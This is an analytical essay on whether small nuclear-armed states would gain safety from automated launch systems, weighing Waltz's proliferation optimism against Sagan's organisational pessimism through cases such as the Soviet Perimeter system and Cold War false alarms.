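# Would small nuclear arsenals automate command safely? Proliferation optimism and pessimism applied to automated launch systems

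## The Sagan–Waltz debate and the parts of nuclear command that can be automated

The Sagan–Waltz debate is a long-running dispute in international relations about what happens when more countries acquire nuclear weapons. It is named after the American political scientists Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz. Waltz, who died in 2013, held that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious and so make war less likely. Sagan, of Stanford University, holds that the military organisations that control them are likely to cause wars or accidents that no sensible government would want. Specialists call Waltz's position proliferation optimism and Sagan's proliferation pessimism.

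The Sagan–Waltz debate began as a dispute about people and institutions, but nuclear command also depends partly on machines. Sensors detect missile launches, networks carry orders, and the Soviet Union built a system for ordering retaliation if its leaders were killed. A government with a few dozen warheads and a dangerous enemy might badly want such machines. Optimists and pessimists have reason to disagree about whether they would make that government safer or more prone to accidents. The evidence is mostly indirect, because no state with a small arsenal has publicly confirmed that it operates an automated launch system. North Korea has a law that provides for automatic strikes, but the law does not establish that it has a working system to carry them out.

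### What Waltz and Sagan disputed

Waltz made his case in 1981 in "More May Be Better", a short monograph in the Adelphi Papers series from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, calls it the classic statement of the optimist view. Waltz thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either rapid spread or no spread, because leaders who can see how much damage retaliation would do to them will avoid provoking it. He was disputing the assumption, which most governments and newspapers still share, that each new nuclear state makes the world more dangerous.

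Sagan replied in 1994 with "The Perils of Proliferation" in *International Security*. Earlier critics had doubted that deterrence would hold in particular regions, but Sagan complained that none of them had offered a theory to rival Waltz's. He based his own on the study of organisations, arguing that militaries have biases, routines and interests of their own, and that new nuclear states will often lack the civilian control that keeps these in check. Sagan and Waltz then published revised versions of their essays together, with rebuttals, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), with further editions in 2003 and 2012.

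Knopf points out that optimists and pessimists judge the spread of nuclear weapons by the same three tests. No one must launch a preventive attack while a state is still building its arsenal, the new arsenal must be able to survive an attack and hit back, and there must be no accidental or unauthorised use. Optimists expect new nuclear states to pass all three fairly easily because they have every incentive to, while pessimists expect a gap between what governments intend and what their organisations do. Automation bears most directly on accidental use, but the motive for it is the worry about surviving an attack, so an argument about automated launch always involves both the second and third tests.

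Waltz also bears the heavier burden of proof. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, observed in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) that a single disaster would prove Sagan right, whereas Waltz needs every case to turn out well. Knopf argues more formally that a theory can predict most outcomes better than its rival and still be a bad guide to policy if its few failures are nuclear wars.

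### What nuclear command has to do

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to decide on, order and prevent nuclear use. In peacetime, for example, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. If the early-warning network raised an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff, the highest military body, would set up a conference call that probably had to include the political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which did not order a launch but opened the channels for a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the leaders could still choose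 not to respond. In Russia today, the same three officials have briefcase terminals, and Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of them.

Waiting like this only makes sense for a state with a second-strike capability, meaning that it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. That capability depends on how many weapons survive. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers were assumed to survive an American strike, still enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that doubts its second strike has a reason to act on an ambiguous warning and fire before the incoming missiles land.

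Surviving missiles are useless, however, if nobody is left to order their launch. Decapitation, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut the communications needed to order retaliation, can therefore in principle disarm a country whose missiles are untouched. An old remedy is predelegation, in which leaders authorize subordinate officers in advance to launch under stated conditions. Blair (1993) writes in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that American commanders held such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, under conditions that included loss of contact with national authorities and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

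Predelegation raises the risk of a wrongful launch because it lets more people launch. This is one form of the always/never dilemma, in which nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never go off by accident or without authority. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites Sagan's judgement that no organisation can fully satisfy both demands. Most practical choices meet one demand better by meeting the other less well. China stores the great majority of its warheads apart from their missiles, which greatly reduces the risk of accidental or unauthorised use but makes a launch on proper orders less certain. Soviet designers, working on a command system that had to function during a nuclear attack, aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig reports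 this target from an interview with a Soviet participant, which doesn't show whether the designers met it.

### Three tasks for a machine

"Automated command" can mean that a machine warns of an attack, transmits orders, or decides on or triggers a launch.

Machines took over much of the work of warning long ago because satellites and radars produce too much data, too fast, for people to sift unaided. How much operators can still do varies. Ryabikhin describes a Soviet and Russian design philosophy that gave them a marginal role. The designers of the Oko satellite system first gave operators their own visual channel for assessing a launch. They later removed it, reasoning that highly qualified specialists write and test the algorithm, while an operator has less training and may be emotional. Under this scheme the threat level rises automatically, and the operator can use a separate channel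 to argue that the message is an error.

Automating transmission is less controversial. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of an American network that entered service in 1968 to carry emergency messages to the nuclear forces. A person had to start it, but it could then deliver the message even if an attack destroyed the command centres. They also report that both Russia and the United States could allegedly use automation to re-aim their entire missile forces in about ten seconds. In these cases, people still decide whether to fire. But a fast network leaves less time to catch a mistaken order, so even this kind of automation favours "always" over "never".

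People who worry about automated command usually have the launch decision in mind. This decision too can be automated to different degrees. A machine might recommend a strike, unlock the weapons and leave the last step to an officer, or issue the order itself.

Automated systems also differ in how they work. Older ones follow fixed rules that human experts wrote in advance, such as "if these sensors report this, then do that". Anyone with access can read the rules, and these systems are often very reliable in predictable settings, but they do poorly in situations their writers did not foresee. Learned models, the kind behind most recent artificial intelligence (AI), extract patterns from large amounts of data, including patterns no one had written down. They can also fail in ways that are hard to anticipate, and an enemy can cause failures with doctored inputs. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues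 judged learned models too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. Secrecy makes current uses hard to confirm, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe a working assumption that AI serves mainly in support jobs such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than in launch authority, targeting or advice during a crisis.

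### Perimeter

The best-documented design that came close to automating launch is the Soviet system Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Engineers conceived it in the 1970s as insurance against decapitation. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired forty minutes apart. Blair later worked out from interviews that the first was a communications rocket, which had transmitted a launch order to the second while in flight. A West Hawaii Today (2012) column on Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected the system, says that it went on combat duty in 1985, but according to Ryabikhin the Russian defence ministry gives the year as 1986. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that it was still on duty.

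The account in Horowitz and colleagues, which draws on interviews with former Soviet officers, runs roughly as follows.

1. In a crisis, the authorities switch the system on. In peacetime it stays dormant.
2. A network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors watches for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors register one, the system tests whether communications with the General Staff still work.
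4. A timer runs, for somewhere between about fifteen minutes and an hour, during which an order to halt will stop the process.
5. If no such order comes, launch authority passes directly to duty officers in an underground bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command.
6. The officers launch communication rockets, which fly over the country and radio launch codes down to the missiles in their silos.

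In this version the machine handles the warning and much of the transmission, and it determines who may launch, but a human still decides whether to launch. This amounts to predelegation triggered automatically. The American arrangement that Blair describes used nearly the same conditions but relied on officers to recognise them.

In other accounts, the officers do less. According to Blair, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station, where a small team performs certain mechanical procedures. The rest is automatic. The apparatus detects the explosions and the break in communications, composes the launch order and sends it to the rockets, which fire themselves. The missiles below then launch without their local crews taking part. RAND, the American research organisation, describes the Dead Hand as an automated system that permits a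 launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership, which could describe either version. Some former Soviet officials told interviewers that the country investigated a dead hand but never deployed one, though they may have meant only a fully automatic one.

Part of the disagreement is probably about names. Podvig uses "Perimeter" for the communication system, the rockets that carry the order past the ordinary chain of command. He uses "Dead Hand" for a proposed mode of operation in which a reserve command post would issue the order automatically once it had confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central post. He writes that Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss activating this mode in a period of threat and telling the adversary about it. The same documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and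 that the command system never operated that way. Documents from the time deserve more weight than recollections, so the Soviet Union most likely built the parts of an automatic launch system but kept a person at the last step. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom that person had, and an officer instructed to launch when three lights come on would have little discretion.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even though a doomsday machine cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. Former officers explained that Perimeter was meant to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he were killed would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

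### Small, new and weak

Most knowledge of automated command thus comes from one of the two largest arsenals in history, while the debate about proliferation concerns states with much smaller ones. Kristensen and Korda put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*, which reports the same SIPRI data. The figures below for India and Pakistan come from Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), and the one for North Korea comes from the German broadcaster DW. The figures for Britain, France and Israel are SIPRI's estimates for January 2025. All of these are outsiders' estimates, and the dates are those of first nuclear tests unless the table notes otherwise.

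| State | Estimated warheads | Year of acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | more than 5,000 | 1945 |
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | more than 5,000 | 1949 |
| Britain | about 225 (January 2025) | 1952 |
| France | about 290 (January 2025) | 1960 |
| China | about 620 | 1964 |
| Israel | about 90 (January 2025) | about 1967, never officially confirmed |
| India | about 190 | 1974 (first device); 1998 (weapon tests) |
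| Pakistan | about 170 | 1998 (tests; probably had the capability earlier) |
| North Korea | about 60 | 2006 |

Writers on both sides use "small", "new" and "weak" interchangeably. In Krepon's summary of the 1981 paper, Waltz says that nuclear weapons induce caution, especially in weak states, and that minor nuclear states have better reasons than major ones to avoid fighting. Sagan writes mostly about *new* nuclear states. He regards smallness as a virtue, and recommends that the United States and Russia become more like the nascent nuclear powers that keep very small forces, store the weapons' components apart from the missiles, and put civilians in charge of the warheads.

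The table shows that small arsenals are not necessarily new. Britain and France have small arsenals that are more than sixty years old. Israel's is smaller still and has existed for over half a century. India and Pakistan held their 1998 tests a generation ago, so it is increasingly hard to call either one new.

Weakness here means vulnerability, the chance that an enemy could destroy a state's nuclear weapons, or the means of ordering their use, before the state could retaliate. The warhead counts in the table do not measure it. (Weak civilian government, which worries Sagan, is a separate problem, because a country can hide its missiles well and still fail to control its generals.) Britain and France keep missiles on submarines at sea, where an attacker would struggle to find them, so their forces are small without being especially weak. China shows the opposite combination. It has been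 a nuclear power since 1964, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Yet Horowitz and colleagues, writing in 2019, found that Chinese officials feared a sudden strike on their nuclear forces would go undetected, and worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm.

North Korea is plausibly small, new and weak all at once, so it is a poor case for finding out which of the three matters. The Soviet Union is a better one. When Perimeter went on duty, the country had tens of thousands of warheads and more than thirty-five years of experience with them. Its planners were confident that enough missiles would survive to retaliate, but they doubted whether anyone would be left to give the order.

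## The optimist case: fear of retaliation disciplines both the machine's owner and its enemies

The Soviet Union feared decapitation even though it had tens of thousands of warheads, but Waltz thought that states with only a handful had less to fear than most people supposed. His 1981 paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (the later book with Sagan reused the title), sets three requirements for a deterrent force. The force must be survivable, it must be safe from accidental or unauthorised use, and its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. The first two are among the tests that Knopf describes. Waltz expected new nuclear states to meet all three, largely because they would fear the consequences of failing to.

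### Why a few warheads are enough

Nuclear weapons are fairly small and light, so a state can hide and move them. Waltz pointed out that it is odd to think governments could not hide a bomb when people readily believe that terrorists could. To disarm a small nuclear state, an attacker would have to be sure how many warheads it has, where they all are, and that nobody will move or fire them before the attack lands. In 1962 the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not promise to destroy all of them.

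If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each warhead, and each outcome is independent, it has only about a 35 percent chance of destroying every warhead in an arsenal of ten. Against sixty, roughly the estimate for North Korea, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. Waltz suggested that a small state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies infer a larger number.

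Surviving warheads deter only if the enemy thinks the victim might use them. But after being bombed, a government gains nothing by destroying the enemy's cities, and it may bring more bombs down on its own. A ruthless attacker could therefore count on its victim to hold back. Waltz replied that no state can bet heavily on another state's rationality. A country can sensibly start a conventional war if it will probably win, but in a nuclear war it would need to be certain of winning, because it may lose everything if retaliation comes. Deterrence therefore requires "uncertainty of response, not certainty".

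Waltz applied this to China, whose forces looked weak in the late 1970s. A 1979 study estimated that China had 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and that the Soviet Union had located almost all of them. Waltz replied that locating almost all of them was not enough. He could think of no political aim worth the loss of Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, with no way to be sure that Moscow would not be lost too. He also thought that weak states would find it easier than strong ones to make their threats believable, because they are protecting only themselves and could lose a conventional war so quickly that an enemy can easily imagine them using nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

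Waltz also pointed to retaliation to answer the fear of accidents. He argued that a small state will take good care of its warheads because it does not want to be punished if one accidentally hits another country. It will also have the skill, since a country needs expert scientists and engineers to build nuclear weapons and would have to hire technicians to look after any it bought. He added that the United States, the Soviet Union and China all kept control of their forces even when those forces were crudest and relations among the three were most bitter. Waltz complained that people who worry about a panicked launch forget how careful enemies will be not to frighten a nuclear state into one.

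Waltz did not moderate his view as he got older. In *Waltz Responds*, a reply to Sagan written after North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons, he dismissed the new nuclear states as "puny" and thought it strange to fear weak states now that the strong ones seemed less threatening.

### From warheads to command

Estimates of how many warheads would survive an attack treat each one as a separate target, but all of them depend on a launch order from leaders whom a decapitation strike could kill. A machine that could pass on or trigger that order after the leaders' deaths would fix this weakness.

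An optimist could extend Waltz's argument to automated launch systems, though Waltz did not write about them. The extended argument has four claims, each depending on a different assumption.

| Claimed benefit | What has to be true | Must the enemy know about the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation, so enemies don't try | The system would work after an attack, and the enemy believes this | Yes |
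| Leaders need not fire on an uncertain warning | The leaders trust the system, and enough missiles would survive | No |
| Fewer human errors and unauthorised launches | The machine does predictable work, and its operators know its limits | No |
| Rulers refuse the most dangerous designs | Rulers regard automation as a loss of control | No |

By Waltz's reasoning, a small state probably does not need an automated launch system. An enemy planning a decapitation strike already has to worry that a surviving officer has authority to launch, or will launch without it. Automation would make retaliation more likely, but Waltz thinks the existing uncertainty is enough to deter the attack. Someone who accepts his argument might therefore expect small states not to automate. But governments that believe their enemies are planning to kill their leaders often lack Waltz's confidence in deterrence, which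 makes automation more attractive to them.

### What the enemy has to believe

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a survey experiment on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. (Horowitz also co-wrote the 2019 paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability.) The researchers surveyed more than 100 sitting British Members of Parliament (MPs) and more than 1,000 members of the British public. Everyone read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if the alliance intervenes. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that an automated system would launch the attack if Russian sensors and early-warning systems detected an intervention, while others read that humans controlled the launch in the normal way. The researchers then asked whether the threat was credible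 and whether respondents were willing to respect Russia's red line.

When the threat was automated, members of the public were just over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch, and MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down. But on average, the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable than the ordinary one.

This result is awkward for the theory that automation works by making threats credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs' best guess about the chance of a launch stayed roughly the same, but that they felt less sure of it because the technology is unfamiliar and nobody can bargain with a computer. That explanation is plausible and resembles Waltz's view that deterrence comes mostly from uncertainty, but it was offered after the fact.

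The nine-point gap may also be noise. The article gives no margins of error, but if 100 people split evenly into two groups and answer a yes-or-no question, the gap between the groups has a standard error of up to ten points, so a nine-point gap would often appear by chance. With 1,000 people the standard error is about three points, which makes the public's 13-point rise much harder to dismiss, although members of the public don't decide whether to attack anyone.

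A bigger limitation is that the experiment told respondents the automated system existed, whereas a real enemy would have to find this out and believe it. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A government that automates its retaliation may give up control without being able to prove it, because it can hardly demonstrate the software before a war. Schwartz and Horowitz add that no state is likely to share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, states without such a system also have a reason to claim they have one.

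Leaders can partly remedy this by staking their reputations on public statements, which enemy spies may confirm. Schwartz and Horowitz also argue that a threat can have some effect even if the enemy doesn't fully believe it. An enemy that sees a modest chance that the system exists may still be more cautious, which is Waltz's argument again.

The scenario is also very different from a small arsenal defending itself. Russia has thousands of warheads, and in the experiment it was using one of them to protect a conquest. That threat was hard to believe to begin with, since NATO could retaliate, so automation had a lot of room to make it more believable. A small state would be threatening to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own capital. If Waltz is right that such threats are already believable, automation would add less. A small state might also find it harder to convince anyone that it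 had built the machine, whereas Russia has the precedent of Perimeter.

### Threats in the service of conquest

The experiment raises another problem for optimists because Russia was the aggressor in its scenario. Waltz thought nuclear blackmail seldom worked. He argued that nobody would believe the threat unless the country making it had a nuclear monopoly or had already committed troops and suffered losses, as the United States had in Korea by 1953. In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, seemed to threaten massive retaliation for minor provocations, and that spring the successful siege of the French base at Dien Bien Phu showed the limits of such threats. If automation can make an implausible threat more persuasive, it weakens one of the restraints Waltz relied on.

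*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review essay in The National Interest on the second edition of Waltz's book with Sagan, makes a related objection without mentioning automation. If leaders will always give way rather than risk a nuclear attack, then each side has a reason to threaten the other and dig in, expecting it to back down. The advantage goes to whoever will run the greater risk. The essay points out that Soviet foreign policy became tougher after the Soviet Union broke the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, and that American leaders accepted a showdown over Cuba in 1962 although they knew at the outset that it might lead to general war.

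Neither episode ended in nuclear use, so Waltz could cite both in support of his view. But in both, leaders knowingly took risks that he thought nuclear weapons would deter them from taking. In such a contest, a machine that removes the option of backing down is valuable to whichever side installs it first, but if both sides install one, neither can back down.

### A leader who can afford to wait

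Automation could also calm its owner enough to wait out an uncertain warning, as Perimeter was meant to do. This would help meet Waltz's requirement that a force not have to fire early. It also avoids the problem of proof, because the leader has to convince only himself.

The benefit of a dead hand depends on whether the leader fears losing the people who give orders or the missiles. It guards against the first loss but doesn't protect the missiles. A state with well-hidden missiles and an exposed leadership would therefore gain a good deal from one. If the missiles are easy to find, the leader still has to use them or lose them, because an automated order can't launch missiles that have been destroyed. The Soviet Union was in the first position, but some states with small arsenals may be in the second. Hiding their missiles better would reduce the pressure to launch early more than automating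 the order would.

Secrecy is also risky, because an enemy who has never heard of the system might attempt a decapitation strike, expecting it to work, and set off the retaliation that the system guarantees. Horowitz and colleagues similarly warn that a state may misjudge how much risk its adversary will take to protect its deterrent.

### Fewer human errors

Horowitz and colleagues are wary of automation in nuclear operations but accept that it could make some of them safer. Machines carry out routine tasks more precisely than people, and they don't get tired or distracted. In commercial aviation, satellite navigation, flight-management systems and electronic cockpit displays have significantly reduced the rate at which crews fly working aircraft into the ground. Software that keeps a plane within its safe limits has similarly reduced accidents from loss of control.

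The most promising uses of automation in nuclear command are in warning and communications. Software could help operators recognise false cues, giving leaders more time to think. A clearer view of the enemy's forces could reassure a government that no attack was coming, and an enemy that knew it was being watched closely would have less hope of surprise. Long-endurance uncrewed aircraft could relay messages if an attack disabled a country's satellites, and a network could reroute traffic around jamming or damage without waiting for a technician. Horowitz and colleagues also expect automation to help prevent unauthorised use. One simple example is an electronic lock that opens only when it receives a code from the national leadership.

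Automation may already have made one precaution easier to adopt. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, and American missiles were reportedly aimed at the middle of the ocean. Horowitz and colleagues think both governments were comfortable with this partly because they could restore the wartime targets quickly. But Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still hit the United States.

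None of these benefits requires a machine that decides on or triggers a launch. A government could adopt better data processing, tougher networks and electronic locks without changing who decides to launch. The optimist's comparison with safer airliners therefore supports automating warning and transmission, but a dead hand would need a different argument.

Even in warning, the gains depend on how people use the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and good design can reduce it. During a false alarm in 1983, a Soviet warning system displayed the words "missile strike" when it had measured only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the operator would have been less likely to defer to the machine if the screen had reported only the flash, although he would then have had to interpret the signal himself. They call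 many of the nuclear benefits speculative. Some of the best evidence for these benefits comes from aviation, but aircraft fly every day, and no warning system has ever had to detect a real nuclear attack.

### Rulers who want to keep control

The last optimist claim is that rulers will refuse the worst designs out of self-interest. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would surrender the most important decision of his or her life to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders would be the least willing. It notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also cites an American law for fiscal year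 2025 that calls for a human in the loop, and a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have authority to launch. The article argues that the agreement was easy to reach because neither man would have considered giving AI that authority.

This evidence covers only two large powers, and published tenders are a poor guide to secret nuclear programmes. The psychological argument is convincing for a machine that would overrule a living leader, but much less so for one that acts only after the leader is dead, because it takes away nothing he could still use.

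The desire for control can even be a reason to automate. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could run them. A dictator who distrusts his generals has to choose between officers who might disobey him and software that might fail, and he may prefer the software. Schwartz and Horowitz expect outsiders to see this too, and think claims of automation may be more credible when they come from autocrats known to distrust their armed forces.

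This claim is also in tension with the claim that automation deters decapitation. If enemies know that rulers refuse to give up control, they have less reason to believe in a small state's dead hand. The state could make its claim more believable by admitting that a human officer takes the final step, as in most accounts of Perimeter, but then an attacker can hope that the officer will hesitate. Waltz would reply that no government could risk its cities on that hope. That is a fair reply, but it also works for a state that relies on officers and has no automated system.

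## The pessimist case: organisations fail in ways that deterrence cannot correct

Deterrence works by changing what leaders want to do. Sagan objects that a nuclear launch or explosion can happen without any leader wanting it. The people who store the warheads, watch the radars and relay the orders work in large organisations, which make mistakes that their governments neither intend nor know about. Fear of retaliation gives a government a strong reason to prevent accidents, but it doesn't stop mistakes such as a technician connecting the wrong wire.

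### Rules, rivalries and habits

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan draws on organisation theory, the study of how large organisations such as firms, hospitals and armies behave. He starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people in organisations try to act sensibly but can't gather or digest all the information they would need, so they simplify. They follow standard procedures instead of thinking each case through, and they often take the first option that seems good enough. They look for trouble where their training and experience have taught them to look. They may also chase a narrow target and forget its purpose.

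They don't all want the same things, either. A weapon's crew has different interests from its commanders, and a unit in the field has different interests from headquarters. Some senior officials may put safety first while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their own promotion. What the organisation ends up doing may therefore suit one of its parts better than it suits the country. (Sagan also thinks officers have a particular liking for preventive war and offensive plans, but the argument about accidents does not depend on that.)

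Routines also cause failures when people keep following them after circumstances change. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser believed that they deterred an attack. The Egyptian air force flew patrols and stood ready at dawn, when it expected any attack, and stopped both at 7:30 every morning. The Israelis had noticed this and struck at 7:45, when the planes had landed to refuel and the crews were at breakfast. They virtually destroyed the force within hours.

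Software is an especially rigid kind of routine. An officer can skip a step that has stopped making sense, but a program will still carry it out. Automating a military procedure therefore preserves the assumptions of the people who wrote it, including their guesses about where danger will come from.

### What makes an accident "normal"

Sagan combines this with the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984. Perrow studied hazardous technologies such as nuclear power plants, chemical works and oil tankers, and argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with little slack,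 which leaves no time to recover from the surprises that complexity produces. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the design of the system and not from one gross fault.

Borning (1987) and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describe a false alarm on 3 June 1980 that illustrates the value of slack.

1. A computer chip fails, and screens at two American command posts show random numbers of incoming missiles.
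2. Crews take precautions. In Hawaii, the Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
3. Duty officers at three headquarters confer. They notice that the numbers follow no logical pattern, that the headquarters are receiving different information, and that the one responsible for warning has no sign of an attack.
4. The officers review the raw sensor data and find no missiles.
5. They cancel the alert three minutes and 12 seconds after it began.

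If the computer behind those screens could also send the launch order, step 1 would lead straight to a launch, and nobody could carry out steps 3 and 4. The chip would be as reliable as before, but the new link would remove the three minutes in which people caught its failure.

A program that refused to launch unless the warning headquarters also saw an attack would have stopped this alarm, and it could compare three headquarters much faster than three officers can. But a designer has to think of each such check in advance, whereas the officers could notice that the numbers looked wrong. A timer like Perimeter's would restore some slack, as long as someone could still send the order to halt.

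Learned models would make surprises more likely. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, argue that broadening the role of AI components makes a system harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. They cite older adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. Some worked steadily for a long time and then suddenly began to oscillate, because the calm period had given them too little information to keep their settings right. A self-adjusting warning system might have the same weakness, since it would run for decades with no attacks to learn from.

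### October 1962

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used the record of American nuclear forces to compare Perrow's theory with a more hopeful one, high reliability theory. Supporters of high reliability theory think that training, backups and leaders who put safety first can keep a hazardous system safe for a very long time. Sagan regarded the United States as a hard test for the pessimist case because its military is highly professional and under strong civilian control. Some of his best evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missile sites in Cuba and put its forces on alert.

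Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence, and the alarm went out to other bases. Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), which draws on an interview with Sagan, recounts what happened at Volk Field in Wisconsin. Because of a wiring mistake, pilots there heard the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead of the sabotage alarm, and they started the engines of interceptors armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles. A commander telephoned Duluth to check, then drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them. Sagan says there would have been many more steps before all-out war, but each aircraft would have taken off with a nuclear weapon controlled by a single pilot.

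The next day's incident was a missile test that involved no malfunction. At the start of the crisis, the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and long-range missiles, had secretly fitted nuclear warheads to nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The tenth, already due for a test flight, took off on schedule with a dummy warhead. President Kennedy didn't know about the launch, according to Wright (2015) in *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Soviet intelligence could have detected the warheads being fitted and then seen a missile leave the same base. Sagan found that nobody in the organisations responsible had thought through how this might look to Moscow.

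On 28 October operators at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, were testing their software and displays with a tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba. During the test, a satellite came over the horizon where a missile from Cuba would have appeared. The operators told NORAD, the North American air defence command, that a missile was heading for Florida, and a recheck of the data seemed to confirm it. Wright notes that two safeguards should have caught the mistake, but the office that normally told the station about passing satellites was busy with the crisis, and the other radars that could have checked the reading were not operating. NORAD realised that the alarm was false only when no explosion occurred.

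Moorestown comes close to Perrow's definition of a normal accident. Testing a radar and tracking a satellite are both ordinary events, and they caused a false warning only because they coincided. An automated system that fired on radar warning might well have launched. One that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would not have, so the incident is much stronger evidence against the first kind of system than the second.

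Sagan was also troubled by how little the organisations learned from their failures. During the crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without outside authority. When investigators came, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher command. Procedures stayed the same after the Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Moorestown incidents, and Sagan reports that American commands repeated the same accident-prone operations during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973. He attributes much of this to leaders' preference for blaming junior operators, which clears the leaders and costs less than changing the system. Junior operators therefore learn to keep quiet. A machine that logged every error would help, but only if the people in charge of the log didn't alter it.

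### Luck or skill?

Waltz replies that every nuclear state has so far kept control of its weapons. The American record is striking, given how much went wrong. Blair (2014), reviewing a history by the journalist Eric Schlosser, cites a document that lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents from 1950 to 1968, including 32 serious accidents. None of the weapons detonated full-scale on American soil. In 1980 a maintenance worker in Arkansas dropped a tool that punctured a missile's fuel tank, and the explosion that followed threw a nine-megaton warhead about a thousand feet into the air, but the warhead didn't detonate.

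The absence so far of an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental nuclear war rules out a very high risk, but not one that most people would find intolerable. If each of the 32 serious accidents had carried a 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance that none of them caused one. If the risk of accidental nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the world would have had about a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for 80 years.

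Sagan thinks luck played a large part. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a passage from Sagan's book, which says that the American military handled the dilemma less successfully than the public knew at the time, but more successfully than anyone should have expected. He doesn't blame incompetence. In *Sagan Responds*, a later reply to Waltz, he expects new nuclear states to suffer deterrence failures more often than the superpowers did.

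An optimist can point out that someone caught every one of these errors. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson acknowledges a few false alarms over about fifty years but says that none led to a loss, mainly because of conservative practice. Knopf doubts that the record alone can settle the matter, short of perhaps several nuclear wars, because optimists and pessimists interpret the same near misses differently.

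A telephone call stopped the alarm at Volk Field. At Moorestown, where both planned safeguards were missing, the alarm did no harm because nobody fired before the expected explosion. The London research institute Chatham House observes that people have often averted nuclear use by acting against protocol, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Whether skilled or lucky, these people had time to doubt the warnings, and a machine that launches on warning would remove that time.

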